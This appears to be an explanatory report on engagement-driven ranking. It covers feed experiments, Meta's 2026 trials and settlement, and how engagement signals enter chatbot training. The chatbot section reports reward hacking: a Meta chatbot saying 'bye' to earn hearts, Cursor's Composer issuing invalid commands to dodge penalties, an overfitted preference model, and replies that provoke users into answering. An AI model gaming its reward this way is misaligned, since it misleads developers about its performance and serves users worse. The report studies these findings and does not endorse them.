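The two experiments that found an effect had deliberately changed the posts most likely to cause one. A shift of 1.5 points is small, but it would reverse two and a half years of the rise in affective polarization in the United States, which has been only about 0.6 points a year. The evidence for the shift is not overwhelming, because Stray and colleagues tested ten outcomes, and one result at their level of significance could easily arise by chance among that many. The evidence is stronger because all five of their feeds moved polarization in the same direction, and because the effect is close to what Piccardi and colleagues found. Stray and colleagues detected no effect on support for political violence, empathy for opponents or knowledge of the news.

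Two other changes to Facebook during the 2020 election, removing reshared posts and showing people less from sources that shared their politics, had no detectable effect on attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* The project's newest study, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), is also its most direct test of misinformation. The researchers cut what people saw from untrustworthy sources by about 70% for several months. They found no measurable effect on attitudes, even among those who had been seeing the most. One reason may be that the average user saw little of this material to begin with.

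#### Turning the algorithm on

Gauthier and colleagues noticed that the Meta experiments took the algorithm away from people who had already been using it. If the algorithm changes people when they first encounter it and the change lasts, removing it later won't reveal that change.

X allowed a better test because about a quarter of the participants in 2023 were already using its chronological feed. Among these people, switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved political opinions in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD. Of those who switched, 25.2% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off for its existing users had no comparable effect on opinion. A small sample cannot explain this, because this second group was about three times as large as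 the first.

The likely mechanism is a change in whom people followed. X's ranking promoted conservative posts, and 11.7% of those who switched to it followed conservative accounts afterward, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. People who follow such accounts still see their posts in a chronological feed. This is some of the best evidence from a working platform that a recommender can have a lasting influence on what its users choose, though the researchers did not show that X's system had learned to change people in order to engage them.

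This result may not generalize, because people who had opted out of X's default feed may respond differently from other users. It also doesn't show that optimizing for engagement caused the political shift, because X's owner may have had other aims for the ranking.

Partisanship did not change in either group. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions about current issues change more easily than political identity, which may take much longer than seven weeks to shift.

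#### Telling true from false

Experiments on simulated platforms, where researchers control nearly all of what people see, have also produced conflicting results. Liu and colleagues (2025), whom Stray and colleagues cite, found that short-term exposure to one-sided YouTube recommendations had limited effects on polarization. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes an experiment in which Jason Burton and colleagues found that simple changes to the ranking did affect the beliefs people formed.

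Outside the laboratory, *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* compared Americans' use of social media with their ability to tell true claims from false ones about politics and health. It found no substantial relationship, even among people who called social media an important source of information. Because people chose how much social media to use, the comparison cannot rule out effects that cancel out, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that feeds have badly damaged most users' grasp of the facts.

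### Why exposure is easier to change than belief

A ranking determines what people see, so an effect on exposure is almost guaranteed. One referee for the Bluesky experiment thought such a result sounded more like a check that the algorithm worked than a finding. Software can also record every post. Beliefs, however, depend on family, schooling, television and years of earlier experience, and researchers have to ask about them in surveys.

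Detecting small effects also requires very large samples. Suppose researchers compare two equal groups once and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. They need about 270 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.24 SD, the effect of Twitter's ranking on partisanship in the feed. They need about 17,000 in each group to detect 0.03 SD, about the size of the effect on polarization that Stray and colleagues found. Surveying the same people before and after reduces these numbers, but an experiment with a few hundred people per group will still usually miss an effect of 0.03 SD. A finding of "no detectable effect" from such an experiment is therefore weak evidence that there is no effect, whereas the large Meta studies can rule out big effects over a few months.

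An effect too small to matter to one person might still matter across a country, and it might grow. Stray and colleagues expect that changing everyone's feed would have a larger effect than their experiment did, partly because less polarized users share less polarizing posts. Their extension also didn't change feeds on phones, where most people use social media. These expectations are reasonable, but nobody has tested them at full scale.

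Ranking algorithms influence even chronological feeds. People often follow accounts that an algorithm first showed them, and those accounts then appear in their chronological feeds. The people who post in them may also have learned what the ranking rewards, as publishers and parties told Facebook they had under MSI. Both groups in an experiment see these posts, so comparing the groups doesn't measure the posts' effect, and a company's A/B tests have the same limitation. Publishers also have no reason to return to what they posted before when an experiment changes the feeds of only a few thousand readers.

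Studying a whole platform over several years can reveal changes that these experiments miss, though their cause is less certain. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* tracked more than 5 million posts by 40 American news organizations. Between 2021 and 2024, while Facebook was making news less prominent, reactions to these posts fell by 78%. Reactions to posts by non-news pages, such as those of shops and sports leagues, rose by the same percentage, so a general decline in Facebook use cannot explain the fall. The news organizations responded by posting more. Counts of posts and reactions don't show whether the articles became angrier or calmer, or what readers came to believe without them.

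## How far was money the cause, and what made the companies change course?

Facebook and YouTube get most of their income from advertising. For services like theirs, that income is roughly:

advertising revenue = hours of use × ads shown per hour × price per ad

The core argument that revenue pressure changed the objectives is that 10% more use brings in 10% more money if the number of ads per hour and their price stay the same. But a company can also change the number of ads or their price. Facebook could have made up for a 5% fall in time spent, which is what Zuckerberg reported for late 2017, by showing about 5.3% more ads per hour. Whether that works depends on how many people leave when the ads increase. *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods* (Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed two field experiments and found that users of Facebook and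 Instagram respond little to the number of ads. If Facebook had only wanted money quickly, showing more ads would have been easier than rebuilding its ranking formula.

### Goals for time spent

Executives did want people to use their products more, and the trials of 2026 produced direct evidence of it. In February, Mark Lanier, a lawyer for a young woman suing Meta and YouTube, showed a Los Angeles jury a 2015 email in which Zuckerberg said his goal for 2016 was to increase the time users spent by 12%. Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026) cites the Wall Street Journal for this and includes Zuckerberg's reply that the company no longer has such goals. An article from Macquarie University describes the goal as specifically about teenagers' time.

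Zuckerberg also gave a deposition for a trial in New Mexico. He denied that Facebook and Instagram are addictive but conceded that time spent had been "one of the major engagement goals", according to Lee (2026) in *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*.

Lanier produced a document showing that Meta aimed to increase the time 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, which requires users to be at least 13. Zuckerberg answered that he did not remember the context of an email from more than ten years earlier, WYSU (2026) reported. The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’* describes a 2016 email that gave Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent" and was an exhibit in a later trial in Oakland.

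A 2017 email is weaker evidence than you might expect from how often it is quoted. Macquarie University's *Zuckerberg borrows Big Tobacco playbook in landmark social media addiction trial* quotes its line "Mark has decided the top priority for the company is teens". Judging by the wording, someone else was reporting Zuckerberg's decision, and the sentence includes no target for time spent.

Most of these documents predate meaningful social interactions (MSI), so they don't explain why Facebook adopted it. When Zuckerberg announced MSI, he warned that time spent would fall, which supports his testimony that the company had moved away from its old goal. But it may not have moved very far. IBTimes UK reports that Instagram had an internal target of 40 minutes a day in 2023 and planned to reach 46 by 2026. Those figures could be forecasts rather than targets, but either way Instagram was still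 planning around time spent.

### Four explanations

The companies may have been seeking short-term revenue, trying to keep users for years, reacting to rivals, or favoring whatever a brief A/B test could measure. Each explanation fits some decisions better than others.

Short-run revenue does not explain the changes in objective well, though the evidence against it is weaker than it seems. YouTube lost about a fifth of its daily views as soon as it switched to watch time, and Facebook expected its users to spend less time on the site. A company worried mainly about the next quarter would have hesitated to accept those losses, but a loss of views or time is not necessarily a loss of revenue. A view that ends after a few seconds is probably worth little to an advertiser, and Facebook was forecasting higher ad sales even as time on the site fell. Neither company has published how its change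 affected revenue.

The wish to keep users best fits what Facebook did in 2018. People inside the company feared that the decline in commenting and posting would lead users to leave. Within months, Facebook began relying less on its meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric in India, after it found that the metric was reducing daily users there.

Competition helps explain YouTube's choices in 2012, when it was measuring itself against television, and Facebook's after 2020, when TikTok was growing. It explains MSI less well, because Facebook was cutting back on viral video in late 2017 even though YouTube had reached a billion hours of viewing a day a year earlier.

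The companies' preference for measurable things explains much about which new objectives they chose, but little about why they changed the old ones. YouTube went from counting clicks to counting minutes, and Facebook gave points for comments. A two-week test can measure any of these, but not whether someone was glad a month later to have spent the evening that way. The same preference helps explain why the objectives were so hard to change afterward, since a team that wanted to demote harmful posts could see the lost sessions within days but couldn't see the benefit.

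Money underlies all four, since companies want to keep users and beat rivals largely because users bring income. This holds even without advertising. In 2019 Netflix sold subscriptions and no advertising, and it too judged its recommender by retention and engagement. Revenue pressure therefore explains well why both companies wanted an objective tied to use, but it doesn't explain well which objective they chose or when they chose it.

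Shareholder pressure is also an unconvincing explanation for Meta's choices. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes through a special class of shares, so investors who disliked a fall in engagement could complain or sell, but could not replace him. This helps explain how Facebook could accept the loss of 50 million hours a day. It also makes the refusals harder to excuse, because no investor could have forced them on him. When his staff proposed removing downstream MSI, the reshare boost, from more of the feed, Zuckerberg would not accept a material loss of MSI.

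### A longer test can change the profitable choice

A study of Google's search advertising shows how much the length of a test can matter when the business goal stays the same. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) asked whether people who see poor ads learn to ignore ads in general. An ordinary A/B test would miss this if it ended before people's habits changed.

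Running the test for longer isn't enough by itself. Showing more ads has a large immediate effect on clicks, and that effect varies with the season and with other changes to the system. These variations can hide the slow change in users' habits, which is usually much smaller. Hohnhold and colleagues found it basically impossible to correct for the variations with statistics.

They instead changed the experiment so that, after one group had seen the new version for months, both groups got identical ads. Any difference in clicking then had to come from what people had learned earlier. This measured the learning only at the end, so to follow it as it happened, they added another group that got the new version but was made up of different, randomly chosen users each day. (Google used browser cookies to stand for users.) On any day, both this group and the long-running one saw the new version,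 but only the long-running group had had time to get used to it.

Across ten changes to the system, people's willingness to click moved toward a new level along a curve that was steep at first and then flattened. Here is an invented case of that shape. A site that gets 1,000 ad clicks a day removes its worst ads, and clicks drop at once to 960. As users find the remaining ads more useful, their willingness to click rises, eventually by 6%:

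clicks on day t = 960 × [1 + 0.06 × (1 − e^(−t/60))]

| Day | Old version | Fewer, better ads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 960 |
| 14 | 1,000 | 972 |
| 90 | 1,000 | 1,005 |
| Eventually | 1,000 | 1,018 |

If each click is worth the same, removing the bad ads lowers income for about ten weeks before it breaks even. Of two companies that both want as much money as possible, one that decides after two weeks will therefore keep the ads, while one that accepts the lower income and waits three months will remove them.

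Google's actual decisions followed the same pattern. In 2011 it changed its search ad auction to account for the long-run effect of showing an ad. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that this had a positive effect on both users and the business. The paper traces users' learning to ad quality, measured by the relevance of the ad and the quality of the page it led to. Hohnhold and colleagues used this link to predict long-run effects from short-run measurements, since few teams can wait three months for every decision.

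This is Google's account of its own success. It gives no revenue figures and rests on a few long studies. It also may not fully apply to social media. People come to a search engine with a purpose and can learn to skip the ads, whereas Goodman and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram users put up with them.

Similar reversals have happened with content, though. Facebook's extra notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year, and YouTube gained watch time over ten weeks by demoting tabloid videos. In such cases an engagement objective was failing even commercially, and a longer test would have served both users and the company.

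A longer test will catch a harm only if the harm eventually reduces use. Someone who returns every night for years to a feed that makes them miserable counts as a success in any retention test, as does someone who enjoys false videos about vaccines. Longer tests are an easy improvement that companies should want anyway, but they won't catch harms to users or other people that are good for business.

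### Staff, journalists and rivals

The companies adopted staff proposals to change the ranking when the changes did little harm to engagement. Facebook removed downstream MSI only from civic and health posts, and when its engineers demoted posts that users called bad for the world, it approved the version that did not reduce sessions. YouTube turned down a rule against borderline videos in 2016 and adopted a similar one in 2019. In each case, staff had proposed the change well before the company acted.

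The influence of the press is harder to establish from the dates. YouTube announced its borderline rule a little over two months before Bloomberg's investigation appeared, and Facebook expanded its tests of a less engagement-driven ranking for political content in August 2021, a few weeks before the Wall Street Journal's articles. Earlier coverage, or reporters' questions before publication, may have played a part. Facebook staff did consider expected criticism when choosing the weight for "angry", asking which number would be easier to defend in public. But the largest change, the turn from friends' posts to recommended video, came from weak growth and the success of TikTok. That change replaced MSI without addressing most of the researchers' objections.

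### Laws about feeds

Legislators have mostly regulated personalization. The European Union's 2022 Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create and to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use a profile of the user. In 2024, New York and California passed laws restricting personalized feeds for minors unless a parent consents.

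Personalization and engagement ranking are different. A feed that showed everyone the day's most commented-on posts would use no profiles but would still reward posts that start fights. YouTube's first recommendations worked this way and showed everyone the same page of popular videos. A feed could also use extensive personal data to find what each user would later say was worth their time. Rules about profiles limit how precisely a company can pursue an engagement objective without forbidding the objective itself.

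The EU's duty to reduce risks is broader. In February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the Act, preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the law, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalized recommender together. A company can respond to a preliminary finding before the Commission decides whether to impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual revenue.

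American governments have less room to regulate. Keller (2026) argues in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* that Congress's inaction left the matter to individual states, and that the First Amendment bars many of the laws state legislators have proposed. State officials turned to lawsuits, which a company can settle by agreeing to terms that a legislature might not be able to impose.

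### The verdicts of March 2026

On March 24, 2026, a New Mexico jury decided against Meta in the state's suit, with penalties of $375 million. A day later the Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed Lanier's client, as Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported, and awarded her $6 million. She was 20, and court papers identified her as K.G.M. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at about nine, and she said that social media addiction had led to depression, anxiety and a distorted view of her body. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial.

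Her lawyers treated the apps as defective products. This made Section 230 less of an obstacle, because the complaint was about features such as infinite scroll and the like button rather than what users had posted. Meta replied that her difficulties had other causes, including problems at home. The verdict is the jury's judgment on that dispute for one person. It concerns the design as a whole, so it does not establish what ranking by engagement does on its own.

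The $6 million award is trivial to either company, but it could matter because Axios counted more than 1,500 similar cases waiting on this one. As an illustration, 1,500 awards of that size would cost $9 billion, though juries would reject some claims and value others differently.

The judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported that Meta appealed in July, and Twin Cities News Talk's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reported that YouTube appealed too. Meta's costs grew in New Mexico, where a court ordered it to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce harms to young people, Tech Policy Press reported in August. The state also won a $25 billion judgment against Meta in a separate case about data privacy.

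### Meta's settlement with the states

A larger trial opened in Oakland in mid-August, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey presenting their claims first. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had refused in June to dismiss the states' claims. On August 26, less than ten days into the trial, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day for the 29 states in the federal case, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

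Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, and JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* set out the main terms:

- about $12 billion in guaranteed payments, which states can spend on things like after-school programs and youth mental health
- a daily limit of two hours for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram combined
- no access for teenagers between midnight and 6 a.m.
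- fewer notifications at night and during school hours
- a feed without personalization, which teenagers can choose
- like and reaction counts hidden from teenagers by default, and a ban on certain filters that imitate cosmetic procedures
- prompts to take a break, and more controls for parents
- a system, due within a year, that tells children under 13, teenagers and adults apart to a set standard of accuracy
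- an independent auditor with access to Meta's staff, systems and data

Most of these obligations last ten years. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that the deadlines started running on August 27 and that the two sides had been negotiating for more than two years. Meta agreed only once a jury was hearing the case, which is good evidence that liability forced changes that staff proposals and bad press had not. James Steyer, who runs the advocacy group Common Sense Media, credited "the prospect of paying real money", along with pending legislation in California. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, thinks the settlement is also a warning to AI developers that they will not get five to seven years to work out how to treat children and teenagers.

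The $12 billion Meta agreed to pay the states is large for a legal settlement, but spread over ten years it is $1.2 billion a year, less than 1% of the $164.5 billion in revenue Meta reported for 2024. AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* lists the amount among the critics' complaints. Florida, which did not join the settlement and is still suing, accused the other states of settling for "peanuts". Texas settled separately for about $1 billion.

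#### What happens to engagement ranking

Meta can still rank by predicted engagement. The listed terms don't specify what the ranking should reward, and they don't change adults' feeds. Teenagers can opt out of personalization, but the personalized feed remains the default. Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law group objected to that default, and King pointed out that infinite scroll also remains. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) calls for more action on the data practices behind the harms.

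The time limit weakens Meta's incentive to make the feed more engaging, but only for heavy users. Once a teenager has used up two hours, a more engaging feed can't keep them on any longer that day. If the IBTimes UK figures are right, Instagram was planning for an average of 46 minutes a day in 2026, well under two hours even with some time on Facebook added. For a teenager near that average, Meta has as much incentive as before.

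Switching to a chronological feed also has mixed effects. In the 2020 election experiment, users saw fewer uncivil posts on Facebook but more posts from untrustworthy sources.

Outsiders will find it difficult to judge whether any of this helps teenagers. The auditor reports to a committee of up to six attorneys general, and the public will get summaries. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, expects the full reports to stay confidential, so parents would not see the data. The auditor's recommendations are not binding, although Meta must write a plan to correct any serious weakness. A company can install every listed feature without reducing harm. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader who testified in Oakland, wanted Meta to be required to show independently measured reductions in harm.

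### The $5 billion that depends on rivals

Meta owes the states about $5 billion of the $17.1 billion only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap become bound to "substantively equivalent obligations" and take on comparable payments. They could do so by settling, by becoming subject to a law with the same effect, or by complying voluntarily and verifiably. Meta would then also tighten its own limits. Scientific American, relying on Meta's statement, describes the condition as a one-hour daily limit, a nighttime mode and age checks at YouTube and TikTok, with each company matching a payment of $5.3 billion.

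Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) justifies this by arguing that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another". Suppose a limit cuts a teenager's Instagram use by 60 minutes a day, and 40 of those minutes go to TikTok. Meta loses an hour of use, but the teenager's total time on the two apps falls by only 20 minutes. If TikTok has the same limit and the teenager has already reached it, the 40 minutes must go to something else.

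Economists call the share that moves to a given rival, here two-thirds, the diversion ratio. Goodman and colleagues found that it depends significantly on how much of people's time a product takes up and how much that time is worth to them. When the ratio is higher, a company that restrains itself loses more to its competitors, and its users benefit less. The settlement also provides for competitors that don't exist yet, since the condition can lapse if a new app of the same kind gains 5 million teenage users who spend at least 30 minutes a day on it for four months.

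The clause is some evidence for the competition explanation, since Meta held back its strictest limits until its rivals had them too. But a company hoping to burden its rivals would want the same clause. Keller, who could find no precedent for the conditional payment, calls it a "bounty" that a corporation pays state officials to impose rules on its competitors. AEI reports the criticism that it amounts to "regulatory capture via litigation". Meta also accepted the first set of limits alone. Competition made restraint expensive, but if Meta could afford to act under threat of a verdict, it could probably have afforded to do some of this earlier. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, made much the same point about Meta's resources.

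The condition may never be met. Gonzalez Rogers asked about this before she approved the deal, according to the Daily Journal. If Meta thought the condition was unlikely to be met, the $5 billion made the settlement look bigger at little expected cost. Clay Calvert, a legal scholar at AEI, says TikTok and YouTube have every incentive to join rather than face lawsuits from the states, but that they may balk at the design changes or the price.

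TikTok has since made a cheaper deal. In September it settled with Alabama for $116.2 million, plus another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general also settle. Keller judges TikTok's promises about the product "pretty weak" next to Meta's, though some of the wording is identical. Meta's settlement includes a clause meant to bring rivals up to a common standard. Under it, a state that gives a rival better terms for comparable claims must give Meta the same treatment. Alabama also settled with Meta, so the TikTok deal could lower that standard by loosening Meta's obligations.

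In late October, CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial* reported the start of another case about endless scrolling and similar features. The settlement does not affect the thousands of claims by individuals and school districts. On November 25, three months after Meta signed, researchers were still saying that the deal would work only if TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat joined it (Spangler, 2026, *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta*).

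## How can engagement measures get into a chatbot's training?

A feed chooses among existing posts, so a company can change what it promotes by changing a few weights. A chatbot writes its own replies, so developers need other ways to optimize it for engagement. They can reward the chatbot for replies that users react to, use those reactions to pick the examples it learns from, or ask paid annotators which replies are more engaging. They can also add features that bring people back, such as memory or suggested follow-up questions. Or they can leave engagement out of training and release whichever version retains the most users.

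Makers of social chatbots have published little about their methods. Most of the detailed evidence comes from Meta and from Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with AI characters.

### Rewarding replies that users react to

Chai was an early case. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) wrote that the critical property to optimize in a social chatbot is how engaging and entertaining it is. Their chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, a reward model scored them, and the user saw the highest-scoring one. This changed which replies users saw but not the chatbot's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

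Nobody graded replies by hand for the main reward models. The team took labels from what users did next: whether they kept the conversation going, and whether they pressed a button asking for a different reply. It then compared three reward models with no reward model at all, over 30 days:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
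| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most did the least to improve retention. The paper's summary links a 70% rise in conversation length to the 30% rise in retention, but in the test that measured both, conversation length rose by only 16.8%. The choice of signal therefore matters a lot, even for a company that cares only about engagement.

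The signal also affects how the chatbot treats people. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) used 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, an experimental Meta chatbot, to train several models that each predicted a different user response. Each model then picked the best of 20 candidate replies generated by BlenderBot. When the model predicted whether the user would reply at all, the share of controversial messages rose from 17% to 24.5% and the share of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%. When it predicted a joyful reply of at least five words, the shares fell to 8.5% and 6%. A language model labeled the messages, though it agreed with human experts more than 90% of the time.

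Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have been provoking users into replying again. That would resemble what happened when Facebook gave a comment 30 points regardless of its tone. However, human judges rated the replies chosen to get an answer no better than BlenderBot's ordinary ones, and clearly preferred those chosen for joy. A company that asked users what they thought would therefore have had a reason to avoid the provocative version.

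#### Training on hearts

Meta later put a user signal directly into reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose the heart emoji, or "love reaction", that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. They wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to interpret and related to long-term satisfaction, which they measured by retention. When hearts made up 10 percentage points more of a new user's feedback, the user's odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher. From a baseline of 50%, that means a chance of about 52%. This is a correlation, and people who already like a chatbot may send more hearts.

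The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, then used it alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Three versions of the chatbot differed only in the weight on hearts:

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
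| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, because only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. Helpfulness fell considerably. Replies became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The "bye" column shows reward hacking. Users tend to leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely to receive one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes turn after turn, to people who had not finished. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Training on a sign of engagement can make a chatbot end conversations early, the opposite of what critics usually fear. Han and colleagues list retention and trust among the signals to explore next.

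#### When the signal follows finished work

User signals can measure things other than time or affection. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, trains its coding model Composer on how users respond to it, and can release a new version as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that in one A/B test, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. A programmer who keeps an edit has usually found it useful, so kept edits are a much better proxy for value than long conversations.

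Composer still found ways to cheat. The team had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so the model learned to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The engineers noticed both problems and changed the reward. They argue that users trying to get work done expose cheating quickly. That is plausible for code that fails to run, but someone who enjoys flattery has no similar reason to complain.

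User signals also contain less information than their volume suggests. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested whether a model improves by learning from what users write after an unsatisfactory answer, such as a request for clarification. Learning from these replies helped on short questions written by researchers but not on longer, more complex ones.

### Meta's CharacterFlywheel

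*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account of a company optimizing chatbots for engagement. It covers the models behind the AI characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal is "improving user engagement breadth and depth". Meta's team started with Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model, and took it through 15 versions. It developed seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight between August 2024 and spring 2025.

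The team could not train on engagement directly, so it trained other models to serve as proxies for engagement. Training works by calculating how a small change in each weight would alter a score, and no formula connects a weight to whether someone later opens Instagram.

#### Asking annotators what is engaging

The main stand-in is a preference model. Trained annotators read a character's description and the conversation so far, then chose the more engaging of two possible replies. The preference model gives each reply a score r, and training minimizes:

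loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If the chosen reply scores one point more than the rejected one, the model's predicted probability that it is the preferred reply is 73%. Training pushes the scores apart where annotators had a clear preference. The team left out pairs that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the model would not learn to score replies on those features instead of quality.

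Annotators did not always agree about what is engaging. By the end of 2024, the preference model matched their choices on 74.6% of pairs from recorded conversations and 65% of pairs from live ones, where guessing would get 50%. Its scores were still good enough to guide the reinforcement learning as the main reward. A company can thus optimize a chatbot for engagement just by putting the word "engaging" in the annotators' instructions, without rewarding the chatbot for anything users do.

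#### Letting users' behavior choose the examples

The team also trained user-signal models, most of which predict the chance that a user will take a particular action after a reply. It tried five signals and kept two: p(continue), the chance that the user continues the conversation within ten minutes, and p(thumb up), the chance that the user gives a thumbs-up.

Both helped to select training data, through a procedure called rejection sampling:

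1. Take a conversation from recent user traffic and have a model write several possible next replies.
2. Score the replies and pick the best.
3. Keep it if its score passes a threshold, and discard it otherwise.
4. Train the next version of the chatbot to imitate the replies that remain.

Annotators might like two replies equally, while users are more likely to continue the conversation after one of them. The team can then choose that reply as a training example, and the next version of the chatbot will write more like it. The chatbot learns from examples chosen partly because they keep users talking, even though it never receives a reward for that.

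Nie and colleagues decided against using these signals as a direct reward because they are too easy to exploit. Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, and the team likened this to ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. Users also tend to save the thumbs-up for the final answer rather than give it to a clarifying question, so the model undervalues clarifying questions. Filtering has a weaker effect than a direct reward because it can only choose among replies that a model already writes. It still shifts the model in the same direction, and the team repeated it with every new version.

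The choice of conversations also mattered. In one A/B test, reinforcement learning on conversations from the latest version's users raised depth by 10.6% compared with using older ones. The team first looked for difficult conversations by choosing those with low scores, but this gave romantic and other role-play four times its normal share. It instead chose conversations where the scores of possible replies varied widely. A chatbot can also learn bad habits by copying the style of the conversations it trains on. In one experiment, the team hid all emojis from the reward model, but the chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply because of this copying.

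#### Breadth and depth

The final judge of each version was an A/B test lasting seven days, typically with 10% of traffic in each group. The two measures are:

breadth = average, over all users in the group, of (days active / days in the test)

depth = total activity / number of users with any activity

lift = 100 × (result for new version / result for current version − 1)

The report does not define "activity" exactly, but an appendix mentions each user's "total sends", so depth is probably the number of messages sent.

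If four users are active on 0, 1, 2 and 4 days of the week and send 0, 10, 20 and 60 messages, breadth is 7/28, or 25%, and depth is 90/3, or 30 messages. If a new version then drives away the person who came once, breadth falls to 6/28, about 21%, but depth rises by a third to 80/2, or 40 messages, even though people sent fewer messages in total. A company that looked only at depth could improve its results by driving away casual users, which is a good reason to report both measures.

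These were the lifts for the eight public releases:

| Version | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight versions as improvements on both breadth and depth, but their own figures show six, since version 8 lost breadth and version 12 lost depth. Both gains were statistically significant in four of the tests (versions 10, 11, 13 and 14). If each test compared a version with the one before it, and if the gains lasted, they would compound to about 21% more breadth and 74% more depth. Week-long tests can't show whether the gains lasted, and the team says that model updates do not account for all of the growth in engagement over the period.

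#### The failure of version 12

On conversations from users, the preference model scored version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time. On conversations from Meta's internal testers, it did so only 43.7% of the time, and in the A/B test users sent slightly fewer messages. The team concluded that it had optimized too hard. The chatbot had learned to write unusual replies that the preference model overrated, as Goodhart's law would predict.

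The team then adopted a rule that a new version's win rate should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. The report credits this rule for the recovery that followed, but its own data support this only weakly. Version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on user conversations and produced the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 also exceeded the limit and did well. Disagreement between the results on the two sets of conversations seems to be a better warning sign, since version 12 is the only release with a win rate well below 50% on the internal set.

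More importantly, the rule protects engagement from a faulty preference model, but it doesn't protect users from harmful ways of increasing engagement. If a version had kept people talking by making them dependent on it, both win rates and both engagement measures could have risen, and the team would have recorded a success.

#### Safety checks and missing measurements

Meta did have separate safeguards. Classifiers checked characters when users created or changed them, and the system rejected any that broke a required rule. Uncertain cases went to human reviewers. Other filters blocked unsafe messages and replies, and removed unsafe or identifying material from the training data. Before release, a new version had to pass automatic tests and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behavior.

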